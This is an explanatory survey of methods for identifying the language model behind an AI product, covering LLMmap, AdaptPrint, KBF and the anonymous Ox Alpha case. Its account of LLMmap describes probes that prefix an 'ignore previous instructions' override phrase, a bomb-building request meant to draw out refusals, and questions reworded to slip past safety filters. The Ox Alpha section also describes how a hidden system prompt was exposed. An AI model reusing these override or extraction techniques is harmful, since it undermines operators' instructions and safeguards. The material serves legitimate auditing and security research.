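# Identifying the model behind an AI product from its answers

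## What can be identified behind an AI product, and from what evidence

Model identification, which researchers usually call LLM fingerprinting, means working out which large language model (LLM) writes an AI product's answers by studying what the product sends back. A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Training one is expensive, so many companies build on somebody else's. They rent access to a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or download one that its developer has made public, and put their own brand on the product. Some of these companies (operators, from here on) name the model they use, some name a model they aren't running, and others don't disclose it. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, mention fairly innocent reasons for not disclosing it, such as keeping the freedom to upgrade and giving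 attackers less information.

Customers who pay for an expensive model want to know whether they are getting it, and developers whose licence bans commercial use want to know who is violating it. Security testers want to identify the model because an attack tailored to it works better than a generic one. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) based the approach in *LLMmap* on tools that identify a remote computer's operating system from its responses to unusual network traffic. They acknowledge that attackers can use their approach too.

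In this field, a fingerprint is a measurable pattern in a model's behaviour that distinguishes it from other models. The pattern is unintentional, and *FLIPS* (2026) uses this to distinguish it from a watermark, which a developer adds in advance. Outsiders can examine only a product's outputs. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), methods that use only outputs are less reliable than methods that inspect the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), because outputs are more random and less stable.

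### The path of one request

A message typed into a shop's chatbot may first pass through a gateway, a service that offers many companies' models through one address. OpenRouter's *Provider routing* describes a gateway where many companies can host the model listed under a single name. For each request, OpenRouter picks a host at random, with better odds for those that are cheap, fast and reliable. If that host fails, another takes over. Two identical requests a minute apart can therefore run on different companies' machines. A relay is an unofficial service that resells access to other companies' models, and its customers have to trust its claim about which model answers.

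The next component may be a router, which chooses between models. *Invisible Traces* (Bhardwaj and Mishra, 2025) gives the example of a support chatbot that sends easy questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo and hard ones to GPT-4. It also describes chaining, where one model's output becomes another's input and the final text carries traces of both.

Safety rules can also trigger a switch between models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, automated checks run on every request to Opus 5.5, and a virology request that they flag goes to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic's own apps show a notice and label the reply with the model that wrote it, but customers who connect their own software have to set up this fallback themselves. A tester who sends a query that looks dangerous may therefore get a genuine answer from a different model than the one under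 test.

The product then adds more text to the message. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's words, usually out of the user's sight ("You are Mia, a cheerful shopping assistant"). Retrieval adds documents, such as the shop's current stock list. The tester may therefore have written only a small part of the model's input, and Li and colleagues point out that a long system prompt can shape the answer more than the question does.

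The model's tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Different model families split the same sentence in different places. The model then uses these tokens to compute a probability for every possible next token. The serving software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the model gives "Lenovo" a probability of 0.6, "Dell" 0.3 and "Apple" 0.1. At temperature 1, these probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and near zero, "Lenovo" is drawn almost every time. The same model can therefore give consistent or varied answers depending on the temperature, which the tester usually can't see.

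The weights may also differ slightly from the ones the developer released. Quantization stores them at lower precision, such as 4 bits each instead of 16, to save memory and computation. OpenRouter lets customers filter hosts by precision (one option is "unknown") and warns that quantized models may do worse on some prompts. Whether a 4-bit copy still counts as the advertised model depends partly on what the seller promised, so fingerprinting can't settle the question.

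Finally, a filter may block or rewrite the reply. Bhardwaj and Mishra note that post-processing can remove repeated phrases and other stylistic habits that fingerprinting methods use. The system prompt, sampling settings, precision and other settings and software around the weights make up the serving configuration. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from distinguishing a change of model from a change of configuration.

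### What reaches the tester

In a chat window, a user can see the text of the reply, how fast it appears and perhaps a label with a model's name. An API (application programming interface), through which software sends requests, returns more information. The example reply in OpenAI's documentation includes a model name and a count of the tokens used, along with the text.

Token counts are good evidence of which model is behind a product. Tokenizers differ, so the same paragraph can be a different number of tokens on two candidate models. Counts can also reveal hidden text. The word "hi" should use only a few tokens, so the survey *Who do LLMs self-identify as* treated a count above ten as a sign that the host had added its own system prompt. An earlier survey from March 2026, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, had to leave out 25 models because every available host added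 one.

Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each token of its reply. OpenAI offers this as an option. Without it, a tester has to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. Estimating a probability of 0.6 with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,400 queries this way, whereas a log-probability gives the number in one. *FLIPS* calls methods that use log-probabilities potentially powerful, but they cannot be used where the operator withholds the data. Anthropic's guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software library, *OpenAI SDK*, lists the option as ignored. The guide's examples use Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model.

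The model name in an API reply is weaker evidence than it looks, because whoever runs the endpoint (the address that takes queries and returns answers) fills in that field. The "system fingerprint" has the same weakness. RubyDoc.info's *OpenAI::Models::Chat::ChatCompletion* describes it as a code that represents the operator's backend configuration. If the operator is honest, a new code suggests that something has changed. A dishonest relay can enter any code, and could fake the token counts too.

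### Four questions that need different tests

Identification means determining which of many possible models a product uses. Testers of the anonymous Ox Alpha had no claim about its model to check and many candidates to consider. They traced it through token counts and settings.

Verification tests whether a claim about the model behind a product is true. In January 2026 a user of the programming tool Antigravity selected Claude Opus 4.5, asked the model what it was and got the answer "Claude Sonnet 4". In a forum post, *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity* (2026), the user asked how anyone can check which model is really handling the requests. Verification is in principle simpler than identification, because the tester needs to compare the tool's answers with those of only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, obtained from a copy or an official endpoint. If the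 answers differ by more than chance and configuration can explain, the operator may be serving a different model from the one it claims, which is called substitution.

Lineage is the descent of one model from another. A company can take an existing model, the base model, and train it further until its weights and many of its answers have changed. A verification test against the original may then fail even though the new model is derived from it. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) addresses this with prompts optimised to make a base model favour one token over another, a preference that tends to survive later changes to the model. The experiments covered five base models and around 700 suspect models.

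A tester can detect a change in an endpoint without identifying the model behind it, by comparing its current answers with its past ones. In the forum post *GPT-5.2 doesn't work with the Response API*, an OpenAI customer describes a fixed test on one PDF file that normally gave about one error in 300 runs. One day it gave 11, and a notice appeared briefly on OpenAI's platform page saying that a default model was being used in place of GPT-5.2. If errors occurred independently at the old rate, only about one batch in 100 million would have 11 or more, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The count can't show whether the model or something around it changed, but the notice makes a model swap plausible.

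### Matching answers to a model

To identify the model behind a product, the tester needs a list of candidate models. Closed-set methods assume that the right model is on the list and pick the best match. This makes them accurate in laboratory tests but risky in practice, because they pick a model from the list even when the right one is missing. If the product runs on a model released too recently to be on the list, a closed-set classifier will pick an older one, possibly with high confidence.

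Open-set methods don't assume that the model is one the tester already knows. Pasquini and colleagues built one that turns a set of answers into a list of numbers, called a signature, and looks for the nearest signature in a database. A new model can be added to the database without retraining. If no signature is close enough, the tester can conclude that the model is unknown. The tester has to judge how close a match must be, because a stricter limit misses more known models but mistakes fewer unknown models for known ones.

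Methods also differ in whether the tester writes the questions (active probing) or only sees answers to other people's questions, for example in a company's logs (passive reading). Bhardwaj and Mishra compared the two on eight model families, including Claude, Llama and Qwen. From eight answers to its purpose-built questions, LLMmap identified the right model 74.8% of the time. A classifier that read eight ordinary answers was right 79.5% of the time, and combining the two raised this to 85.7%.

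Passive reading worked best, which is a bit surprising. This may be partly because telling eight families apart is fairly easy, since style probably varies more between developers than between two releases from the same developer.

One problem with active probing is that its unusual questions attract attention. Li and colleagues point out that a safety filter may catch probes containing "ignore your instructions" text, and that a medical assistant may refuse a question about code. Their method, AdaptPrint, asks ordinary questions on the product's own subject and checks which candidate model responds most like the target. It can also reject every candidate. Across 18 system prompts and 27 candidate models, its first guess was right 80.6% of the time, against about 48% for the baseline method.

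### Why asking the model its name fails

The obvious method is to ask the product which model it uses. Bhardwaj and Mishra used a second model to coax the answer out of the target over several rounds, and identified the right model in 31.6% of cases. Adding those results to their best combined method made that method very slightly worse.

Pasquini and colleagues have a table of wrong answers that models gave when asked what they were. openchat_3.5 answered ChatGPT. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered DeepMind, which is Google's AI laboratory. Phi-3-mini, from Microsoft, answered GPT-4, although the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered Phi. Of all the models they tested, only Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 could give its exact version.

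A model may or may not learn its own name from text, and it can learn the wrong one in several ways. Pasquini and colleagues stress training on other models' outputs as a cause. A model trained on thousands of ChatGPT's replies can learn to introduce itself as ChatGPT. The practice is still disputed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese developers drew more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through fraudulent accounts.

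One of the three, Moonshot, makes a model called Kimi K3. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that K3 will produce Claude's dated version codes when a tester supplies the opening words of its reply, while the real Claude models never give those codes for themselves. If anything, then, the codes are evidence that K3 is not Claude under another name, though a hasty tester would take them as proof that it is.

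The system prompt is the other big cause. One line in it can give any model any name, whether for branding or for fraud. It can also supply the right name, which is often the only reason a chatbot gets its version right. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, with no system prompt. They could name the right family but not their size or version. If the same held for Claude Opus 4.5, a genuine Opus might have given the answer the Antigravity user got, "Claude Sonnet 4", so that answer is not evidence of a swap.

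*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that seven of 27 models gave the name of another model as their own. Their outputs were quite different from those of the models they named, so the paper attributed the wrong names to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. This difference is decent evidence against secret rebranding, but weaker evidence against training on another model's replies, which could pass on a name without everything else.

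*Who do LLMs self-identify as* is much broader, covering 190 models questioned in eight languages in 2026 without system prompts. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but wrong names made up only about 8% of all answers, and the median model gave one less than 1% of the time. Errors were rarest in English and most frequent in Japanese, and Claude Opus 4.8 got its name wrong only in Chinese.

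Trick questions make a model's claims about its identity less reliable. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid the question inside stories, pictures and unrelated tasks, and MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations. The rate was much lower in newer releases, falling from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect that developers now train models more firmly to give the right name. That would make the answers of honest products more reliable, but an operator who trains a model further could train in a false name the same way.

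A tester can use wrong names as a behavioural clue, because a model that reliably gives the same false name is easier to recognise. In the 190-model survey, nearly all of Kimi K2's wrong answers were "Claude", whereas Perceptron Mk1 was wrong 88% of the time and spread its answers over more than a dozen identities. Pasquini and colleagues found that "Who created you?" was the most dependable question of this kind, because system prompts affected the answers less than they did for "What's your name?"

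### How often an accusation is right

Any test that compares answers will sometimes be wrong. Its false positive rate is how often it flags an endpoint that serves the advertised model, and its power is how often it detects a real substitution. Most people want to know the probability that a flagged endpoint has substituted another model, which depends on both of these rates and on how common substitution is.

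Take an invented case: 1,000 endpoints, of which 5% are dishonest, and a test with 90% power and a 5% false positive rate. The test catches 45 of the 50 dishonest endpoints. It also accuses 5% of the 950 honest ones, which is about 48. So there are some 93 alarms, and fewer than half of them are right. In general, if d is the dishonest share,

share of alarms that are right = (d × power) / (d × power + (1 − d) × false positive rate).

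If half the endpoints were dishonest, about 95% of those flagged by the same test would be dishonest. In the invented example of 1,000 endpoints picked at random, only roughly half of those flagged are. A pass is more reliable in that example, since only five of the roughly 907 endpoints that pass are dishonest.

Lowering the false positive rate to 1%, with power unchanged, would raise the share of correct alarms to about 83%. Testing the accused endpoints a second time would do even better if the errors in the two tests were independent, because about 40 dishonest endpoints and only two or three honest ones would fail twice. But an honest endpoint that failed because of an unusual system prompt or a different precision setting will very likely fail again for the same reason. The second test therefore has to change something, for instance by using new questions or by comparing against a reference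 that runs under the same configuration.

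## LLMmap: eight questions that tell 42 models apart

LLMmap is a tool that sends an AI product eight fixed questions and uses a trained classifier to identify which model wrote the answers. Pasquini and colleagues designed it for a tester who sees only text and doesn't know the product's system prompt, temperature or retrieval set-up. It was very accurate on 42 models from 2024 and earlier, but its results on newer models are much weaker. Developers of newer methods still use it as a baseline.

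### What makes a question useful

A useful question has two properties. Different models answer it differently, and each model keeps giving much the same answer whatever product it sits in. Let d(a, b) measure how different two answers are. For a question q, the first property means a large value of

average over pairs of models v, v′ of d(v's answer to q, v′'s answer to q),

and the second means a small value of

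average over pairs of configurations s, s′ of d(v's answer to q under s, v's answer to q under s′).

Many obvious questions have only one of these properties. "What is two plus two?" gets the same answer under every system prompt, but also from every model. "What's your name?" separates models well until an operator's system prompt gives the model a name.

Requests for something harmful help tell models apart. Most models refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but they word the refusal differently. The system prompt has little effect on this because developers train models to put refusing ahead of the operator's instructions. Mild moral questions, such as whether racism is wrong, draw on the same training and get longer answers than a refusal, which gives the classifier more text to work with.

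Questions about the model itself work even when the answers are false, because different models make up different things. For example, a model asked how large its training dataset is will often invent an answer. Mixed-language messages test which language the model chooses for its reply.

Pasquini and colleagues also put an override phrase in front of some questions. It told the model to ignore its previous instructions and surrounded the text with stray brackets. Adding an override phrase to "who created you" raised accuracy by 4%. It helped little with harmful requests, where the answers were already stable.

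LLMmap started with about 50 questions, some handwritten and some generated by ChatGPT. There are roughly 537 million ways to choose eight of them, so it used a greedy search. The search first trains a classifier on each question alone and keeps the question that gives the highest accuracy. It then tries adding each remaining question, keeps the best addition, and repeats this until it has eight. This takes about 370 training runs and may miss the best possible set. But it scores each question by what it adds to those already chosen, which matters because some questions that are nearly useless alone help in combination.

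| | Question, paraphrased | Type | Override phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who created you? | Self-description | Yes |
| 2 | How do I build a bomb? | Refusal | No |
| 3 | How large is your training dataset? | Self-description | No |
| 4 | True or false: climate change is a pressing issue | Mild moral question | No |
| 5 | When does your training data end? | Self-description | No |
| 6 | Which LLM are you exactly? | Self-description | Yes |
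| 7 | A greeting in French, English and Spanish | Mixed-language input | No |
| 8 | Is 9/11 real? | Mild moral question | Yes |

### From eight answers to one model

LLMmap uses an existing embedding model rather than searching for particular phrases. The embedding model turns each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. LLMmap joins the two lists and compresses them to 384 numbers. Including the question helps the classifier stay accurate when a tester rewords it to get past a filter.

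A small three-layer transformer, the type of neural network that LLMs use, then combines the eight lists into one. The trainable part of the whole classifier has about 8 million parameters, so the classifier runs on an ordinary computer. The order of the questions makes no difference.

The closed-set version adds a final layer that scores each of the 42 models and picks the one with the highest score. The open-set version uses the 384 numbers directly as a signature. Pasquini and colleagues trained the open-set version by contrastive learning on pairs of answer sets. Training moved the two signatures closer together if both sets came from the same model, even when the system prompts differed, and further apart if they came from different models.

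To add a new model to the database, a tester asks it the eight questions under several configurations and stores the average signature. LLMmap compares signatures by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

### Training on simulated products

To train the classifier, Pasquini and colleagues needed answers from many products whose models were known, so they simulated the products. They ran each of the 42 models in 75 random configurations, which produced 3,150 sets of eight answers. Each configuration combined one of 60 system prompts with a temperature between 0 and 1 and a penalty on repeated words. About a fifth of the configurations also included a template for either retrieval or chain-of-thought. Retrieval templates added four to six random passages to the prompt, and chain-of-thought templates added an instruction to reason step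 by step.

LLMmap used half of the system prompts, templates and sampling settings for training and the other half for testing, so a classifier that had only memorised how Claude 3 Opus answers as a library assistant would have failed the test.

The test products still resembled the training products because both came from the same collection. For ethical reasons, Pasquini and colleagues didn't run LLMmap on anyone else's product. The closest they came was testing it on a local copy of HuggingChat, an open-source chat program with web search, where it correctly ranked Phi-3-mini first.

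### Results on models from 2024

The closed-set classifier identified the correct model 95.3% of the time with all eight questions, compared with about 2.4% for random guessing. Accuracy was about 90% with the first three questions alone, and asking more than eight improved it little.

LLMmap was at least 90% accurate for every model except Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, where its accuracy was about 85%. It mostly confused that model with close relatives such as Smaug-Llama-3-70B, which Abacus.AI made by training the same Llama model further. These mix-ups matter only if the tester wants to know the exact version and not just the base model.

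The open-set version was right 91% of the time on models it had seen in training. To test it on unfamiliar ones, Pasquini and colleagues repeatedly left one model out of training and then added its signature to the database. Accuracy fell to 81%. It was 82% on ten further models that had been used neither to train the classifier nor to choose the questions. The two lower figures are probably the better guide to everyday use, since new models come out often and few testers will retrain the classifier for each one.

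Sometimes the right model isn't in the database. A fixed distance limit was a poor way to detect this, because some models' signatures lie further from their neighbours than others do. Pasquini and colleagues instead trained a second classifier on six summary statistics of the distances, such as their mean and minimum. It correctly classified whether the model was missing in just over 82% of cases.

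That is less useful than it sounds, because the model was missing in half of the test cases. If it were missing in only one case in ten, and the error rate were the same whether or not it was missing, only about a third of the "unknown model" verdicts would be right.

Further training can also move a model away from its signature. Pasquini and colleagues compared five modified versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the original. The version closest to the original had been modified to remove refusals, and it was close because most of its other answers stayed the same. The furthest was a medical version, UltraMedical, which worded its refusals differently and had started to say that OpenAI developed it.

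### Ordinary questions and writing style

An operator who recognises the trick questions can block them or alter the answers, but ordinary questions can also help identify the model. Pasquini and colleagues drew 30 random prompts from a public collection of everyday tasks, such as recommending a film or naming the risks of too much coffee. A classifier trained on the answers reached about 90% accuracy, though it needed many more than three questions to do so.

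Bhardwaj and Mishra went further and gave up control of the questions. Their passive classifier, built on a text-classification model called ModernBERT, needs several answers to pull ahead of LLMmap. With only one, it was right 70.8% of the time, against 71.8% for LLMmap. To combine the two, they took a weighted average of the probabilities:

P(model) = α × P(model from LLMmap) + (1 − α) × P(model from ordinary answers),

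where α is between 0 and 1. LLMmap alone never got above 75% here, far below its original result. Bhardwaj and Mishra had written 60 system prompts of their own and used a different set of models, so the comparison isn't exact, but it does suggest that the 95% figure depends a good deal on the test set-up.

A language model can also design the questions. In *Hide and Seek* (Iourovitski, Sharma and Talwar, 2024), an "auditor" model writes a prompt that several other models answer. A "detective" model then tries to find the two answers that come from models in the same family. The auditor receives feedback on whether the detective was right and writes a new prompt.

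This picked out the right family 72% of the time. The best prompts were long and had many restrictions, such as asking for a 20-line Shakespearean poem with at least six metaphors and several required words. The result depended on which other models were included. The small model Phi-2 was hard to identify because it struggled to follow the instructions. The task is also easier than naming a hidden model, because the detective knows that a matching pair exists.

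### The eight questions on two models from 2026

In *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, Xi (2026) asked LLMmap's eight original questions to two models from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash (released in August 2026). Each model got every question three times through Zhipu's official endpoint. For 14 of the 16 combinations of model and question, the three answers weren't all the same.

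This variation isn't much of a problem for LLMmap, because its classifier is designed to find what stays constant when sampling changes the wording of an answer. More seriously, Xi couldn't tell the two versions apart by their refusals, their formatting or the names they gave for themselves. Both gave their name as GLM by Z.ai, Zhipu's international brand. The Flash version also gave 128,000 tokens as the most text it could handle at once, but its listed limit is 1,310,720.

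LLMmap's released classifier couldn't have named either model, because the 52 models it can recognize all date from before July 2024. The open-set version could store a signature for each, and it might find differences that aren't apparent in the raw answers. Xi concludes that identification by response style fails on models released after the classifier's training data ends. Two closely related models are weak evidence for such a broad claim, but they show that a tester in 2026 can't rely on the 2024 tool as released.

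### AdaptPrint: starting from the product's own answer

Filters in real products can block LLMmap's questions, even when the model is known. Li and colleagues tested the eight questions against two common safety filters, and one flagged three while the other flagged four. They also tested a filter that rejects questions unrelated to a product's purpose. Across 18 simulated products, it blocked 133 of 144 LLMmap questions, but only three of the 54 written by their own method, AdaptPrint.

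A language model writes AdaptPrint's questions. Each question must be narrow enough that a model answers it consistently, but not so easy that every model gives the same answer. Asking for a romantic poem is too open, and asking who won a particular Nobel Prize is too simple. Asking for a comparison of two products for a buyer with several specific needs is about right.

AdaptPrint then compares the product with each candidate model in three ways:

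- It asks the candidates the same question and compares their answers with the product's.
- It gives the candidates the beginning of the product's answer, asks them to continue, and compares the result with the real ending. It does this from three different points and keeps the best two scores.
- It writes a follow-up question based on the product's answer and puts it to the product and the candidates, with the earlier exchange included.

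The last two comparisons reduce the effect of the hidden system prompt. The candidates run under a plain prompt ("You are a helpful assistant."), without the product's instructions to act as, for example, a Docker expert. But the product's first answer reflects those instructions, so a candidate that continues from it gets much of the same context. In a small preliminary test with four models, each model generally gave the highest probability to its own text.

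The similarity score is half cosine similarity between embeddings, which captures meaning, and half Jaccard similarity, which captures wording. Jaccard similarity is the number of short runs of words that two answers share, divided by the number of distinct runs across both. AdaptPrint picks the candidate with the highest total, but rejects every candidate if the gap between the best and the second-best is too small. This rule may well reject a correct match when two near-identical versions are on the list, because their scores will be similar.

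Li and colleagues report 80.6% accuracy with three initial questions and between 56% and 66% with one. On the same 27 candidates, LLMmap got 36.6%, using reference answers collected under a single general system prompt. This comparison is a little unfair to LLMmap because its signatures can average over many prompts. With references from many system prompts and only 12 candidates, LLMmap got 57.4% and AdaptPrint got 87.0%. Many of the system prompts came from real chatbots and were several times longer than those in the original LLMmap evaluation, which probably explains part of the drop in LLMmap's accuracy since then.

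AdaptPrint did worst on Xiaomi's mimo-v2.5, a wordy model, because extra text lowers the Jaccard score even if the rest matches. A different measure of wording fixed most of those errors but reduced accuracy across all models to 32.4%. AdaptPrint also has to query every candidate model again for each product, although the average cost was only about $0.04.

### KBF: obscure facts as a fingerprint

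For verification, which involves checking only one model, *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses facts at the edge of what that model knows. Nearly every model can recall common facts, so these don't distinguish one from another. On very obscure facts, a model guesses, and its guess changes between attempts. On facts in between, the model keeps giving the same answer, while other models often give different ones.

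One example is the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, an industrial chemical, which GPT-5.4 consistently gave as 126 °C. KBF only checks whether the suspect endpoint agrees with the official endpoint, so a mistake that a model repeats reliably is as useful as a correct answer.

In tests on four models, each model repeated its own answers to these borderline questions 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched those answers 44% to 79% of the time. On questions about common facts, other models matched 78% to 96% of the time. On questions about very obscure facts, the models repeated even their own answers less than half the time.

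KBF builds a fingerprint by first having the official model propose facts with numerical answers in 15 fields, including chemistry, astronomy and programming. It can discard questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way. It then asks the official model the remaining questions again under varied settings and keeps those with stable answers. This leaves between 105 and 681 questions per model in the main test.

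The official model then answers the whole set once more, to show how often it disagrees with itself. From this KBF calculates p₀, a 99% upper confidence bound on the normal rate of disagreement. If the suspect endpoint gives n usable answers and k of them disagree with the stored ones, the test computes

p-value = P(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀).

This is the chance of seeing at least k disagreements if the true rate were p₀. If it is below 0.05, KBF reports a different model. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, disagreed with itself on 4.3% of its 681 questions. That gives a p₀ of about 6.4%, so KBF would flag a relay claiming to serve Opus only if it disagreed on roughly 8% or more. The calculation treats the answers as independent, which may not be quite true, since KBF sends its questions in batches of ten.

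Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial endpoints against one another. KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class, and it raised no false alarms in 16 tests of an endpoint against itself. In September 2026 they tested 28 endpoints with new questions, again without a false alarm. Zero false alarms in 44 tests is still compatible with an actual false positive rate of 6% or 7%, which would make many accusations wrong if most relays are honest.

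LLMmap did much worse when Fang and colleagues adapted it to the same task, raising false alarms on five of the 16 honest endpoints. They then tested both methods on five models under six configurations that varied the role prompt, temperature and retrieval. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest endpoint in 19 of 30 tests and missed 14 of 60 substitutions, while KBF made no errors. LLMmap's developers built it to pick a model from a list, not to confirm a claim about which model is running, but auditors have used it on relays.

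KBF is cheap enough to run regularly. One check cost $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, not counting building the fingerprint. It needs access to an official endpoint, and it can't identify the replacement model. A relay that adds web search would also change the answers without changing the model.

KBF is also less likely to detect a replacement that is better than the advertised model, because a stronger model often knows the facts that a weaker one only just knows. It missed 13 of 85 such replacements, and in ten of those the advertised model was GPT-4.1-nano, one of the cheapest in the test. Few customers would complain about getting a better model, but a researcher who needs a specific version for an experiment might.

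## Ox Alpha: naming an anonymous model from token counts and settings

Ox Alpha was the temporary name of a model that Z.ai (Zhipu AI) offered anonymously for six days in August 2026. LLMmap and KBF need stored answers from the right model, and nobody outside Z.ai could have collected any under its real name. Testers traced it to Z.ai anyway, mainly from the settings in its public listing and the number of tokens it reported for each message. Z.ai then confirmed this, which makes the case a rare chance to check such evidence against a known answer.

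### Six days without a named maker

On 14 August, Z.ai announced a model called GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter six days after the announcement. The listing attributed it only to a third-party provider that wanted to stay anonymous. It was free, accepted text, images and video, and could handle 1,048,576 tokens at once.

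Developers adopted Ox Alpha quickly. Netcraft's *Nobody Claimed Ox Alpha, So Its Impersonators Went Unchallenged* (2026) puts its peak usage at more than 5 trillion tokens in a day. The unnamed provider kept every prompt, as Constantin reported in *A free AI model is winning over developers* (2026), so people were sending their code to a company they couldn't name.

Some users were sending their messages to two companies, the operator of a chat page and the model's developer. Before Z.ai announced that it was the developer, Netcraft counted 80 new domains containing "oxalpha" or "ox-alpha". Some hosted chat pages with no apparent link to the developer. These pages stopped working when the free listing closed after the announcement, which is good evidence that they had been passing visitors' messages to that listing.

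According to Xi, users asked Ox Alpha its name about 300 times without getting a credible answer. DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM* describes asking the model how many words were in "the previous message" and reading the reasoning it wrote before answering, which exposed its hidden system prompt. DEJAN also compared Ox Alpha's writing with that of other models by compressing the texts, since similar texts compress better together, and concluded that Ox Alpha was a GLM model. Many people had suspected Google because several of its employees had posted vague hints.

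Ben Davis, an independent researcher, published an analysis on 21 August. 李 reports in *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型* that Davis was "99% certain" the model belonged to Z.ai's GLM-5 series. His main evidence was the number of tokens Ox Alpha used for video, which depends on how many frames a model samples and at what resolution. On four test videos, Ox Alpha used exactly as many tokens as GLM-5V-Turbo, an earlier Z.ai model. Three other candidates, including Z.ai's own GLM-4.6V, had a different pattern of token counts.

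Davis also found that Ox Alpha's token count was 75 higher than GLM-5.3's on each of 25 text prompts. Ox Alpha refused audio, while MiMo v2.5, another candidate, accepted it. Ox Alpha used about 1.3 emoji per 1,000 characters, similar to GLM and Qwen models, while Claude, GPT-5.6 and Grok used almost none.

Xi collected the data for a more formal analysis on 23 August. On 26 August, Z.ai announced that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash, and its post *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash* describes the model as "previously previewed as Ox Alpha". TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported that the company also released the weights. The public version readily gave its name when Xi tried LLMmap's questions on it, so Ox Alpha's earlier silence about its name probably came from the hidden instructions rather than the weights.

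### Narrowing 422 catalogue entries by their settings

Xi proposes a protocol with four stages. The tester recovers the model's launch-day settings from web archives, searches the platform's catalogue for models with the same settings, compares the model's token counts with theirs, and checks behaviour, such as which recent events the model can describe. The result can be a model family, a version line within it (GLM-5.3), a variant (Flash) or, rarely, the exact weights. It can also be "cannot attribute".

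OpenRouter's catalogue had 422 entries on 23 August. Xi removed those that differed from Ox Alpha, one setting at a time:

| Setting that had to match | Entries left |
|---|---|
| None | 422 |
| Handles 1,048,576 tokens at once | 48 |
| Writes at most 131,072 tokens per reply | 6 |
| Always reasons before answering, at maximum effort by default | 3 |
| Accepts text, images and video, and returns text | 1 |

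The three entries left before the last step were GLM-5.3, "glm-latest" (presumably a label for Z.ai's newest model) and Ox Alpha itself. Only Ox Alpha listed video input, so the last step appears to have just matched Ox Alpha to its own entry. The list of three is the useful result, because the other two entries both belonged to Z.ai.

This search couldn't have found GLM-5.3-Flash under its own name, since Z.ai hadn't listed it yet. It could only find a close relative, GLM-5.3, and only because Z.ai gave the two models similar limits. If Ox Alpha had appeared two weeks earlier, GLM-5.3 wouldn't have been listed either. Both limits are powers of two, which are popular choices, and 48 entries shared the first one. Two models can easily have the same setting by chance or convention, so most of the evidence comes from the combination.

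Xi ran the token test on the six entries from the second step rather than on the narrower sets of three or one. This was sensible because listings can be wrong or out of date, so a strict filter might remove the right developer.

Settings can also change between preview and release. GLM-5.3-Flash now handles 1,310,720 tokens, so a tester who compared it with Ox Alpha would find different limits. Z.ai's *Model Overview* rounds the limit to "1M", which fits both limits. The reasoning setting may also have changed, since Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on it in August, but Xi later used it to distinguish GLM-5.3-Flash from GLM-5.3. The protocol starts with archived pages because of such changes.

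### How token counts reveal a tokenizer

*Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026), an amateur investigation from February 2026, is a good introduction to the token test. It examined whether another anonymous model on OpenRouter was Z.ai's forthcoming GLM-5. Suppose one tokenizer treats "elephant" as one token and another splits it into four. If the message "hello" comes back with a count of 2,014, most of it hidden text, and "hello elephant" comes back with 2,018, the added word took four tokens. The tester can learn this without knowing anything about the hidden text.

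davedean sent Pony Alpha 17 short strings and compared the counts with those from four public tokenizers. GLM-4's matched on 16 strings, Qwen2.5's on 11, and DeepSeek-V3's and Llama 3's on 10 each.

Six of the strings, including "Hello, world!", gave the same count with all four tokenizers, so they couldn't help identify the model. On the other 11, GLM-4 matched Pony Alpha's count ten times, and the rest matched it only four or five times. A 15-digit number worked well because it took nine tokens on Pony Alpha and GLM-4 but five or 15 on the others. The control markers that developers use to structure a model's input also worked well, because a tokenizer has single tokens for its own markers and usually splits other developers' markers into several.

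The only mismatch with GLM-4 was a row of three animal emoji, which took seven tokens instead of nine. davedean guessed that Z.ai had updated the tokenizer slightly for a new model. Z.ai later announced that Pony Alpha was GLM-5.

Xi compares two live endpoints instead, so the tester doesn't need a copy of any tokenizer. Let T(x) be the number of tokens in a text x. Endpoint A puts a hidden text a before every message and endpoint B puts a hidden text b. If both use the same tokenizer, their reported counts for a message u are

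count_A(u) = T(a) + T(u)

count_B(u) = T(b) + T(u)

and subtracting one from the other gives

count_A(u) − count_B(u) = T(a) − T(b).

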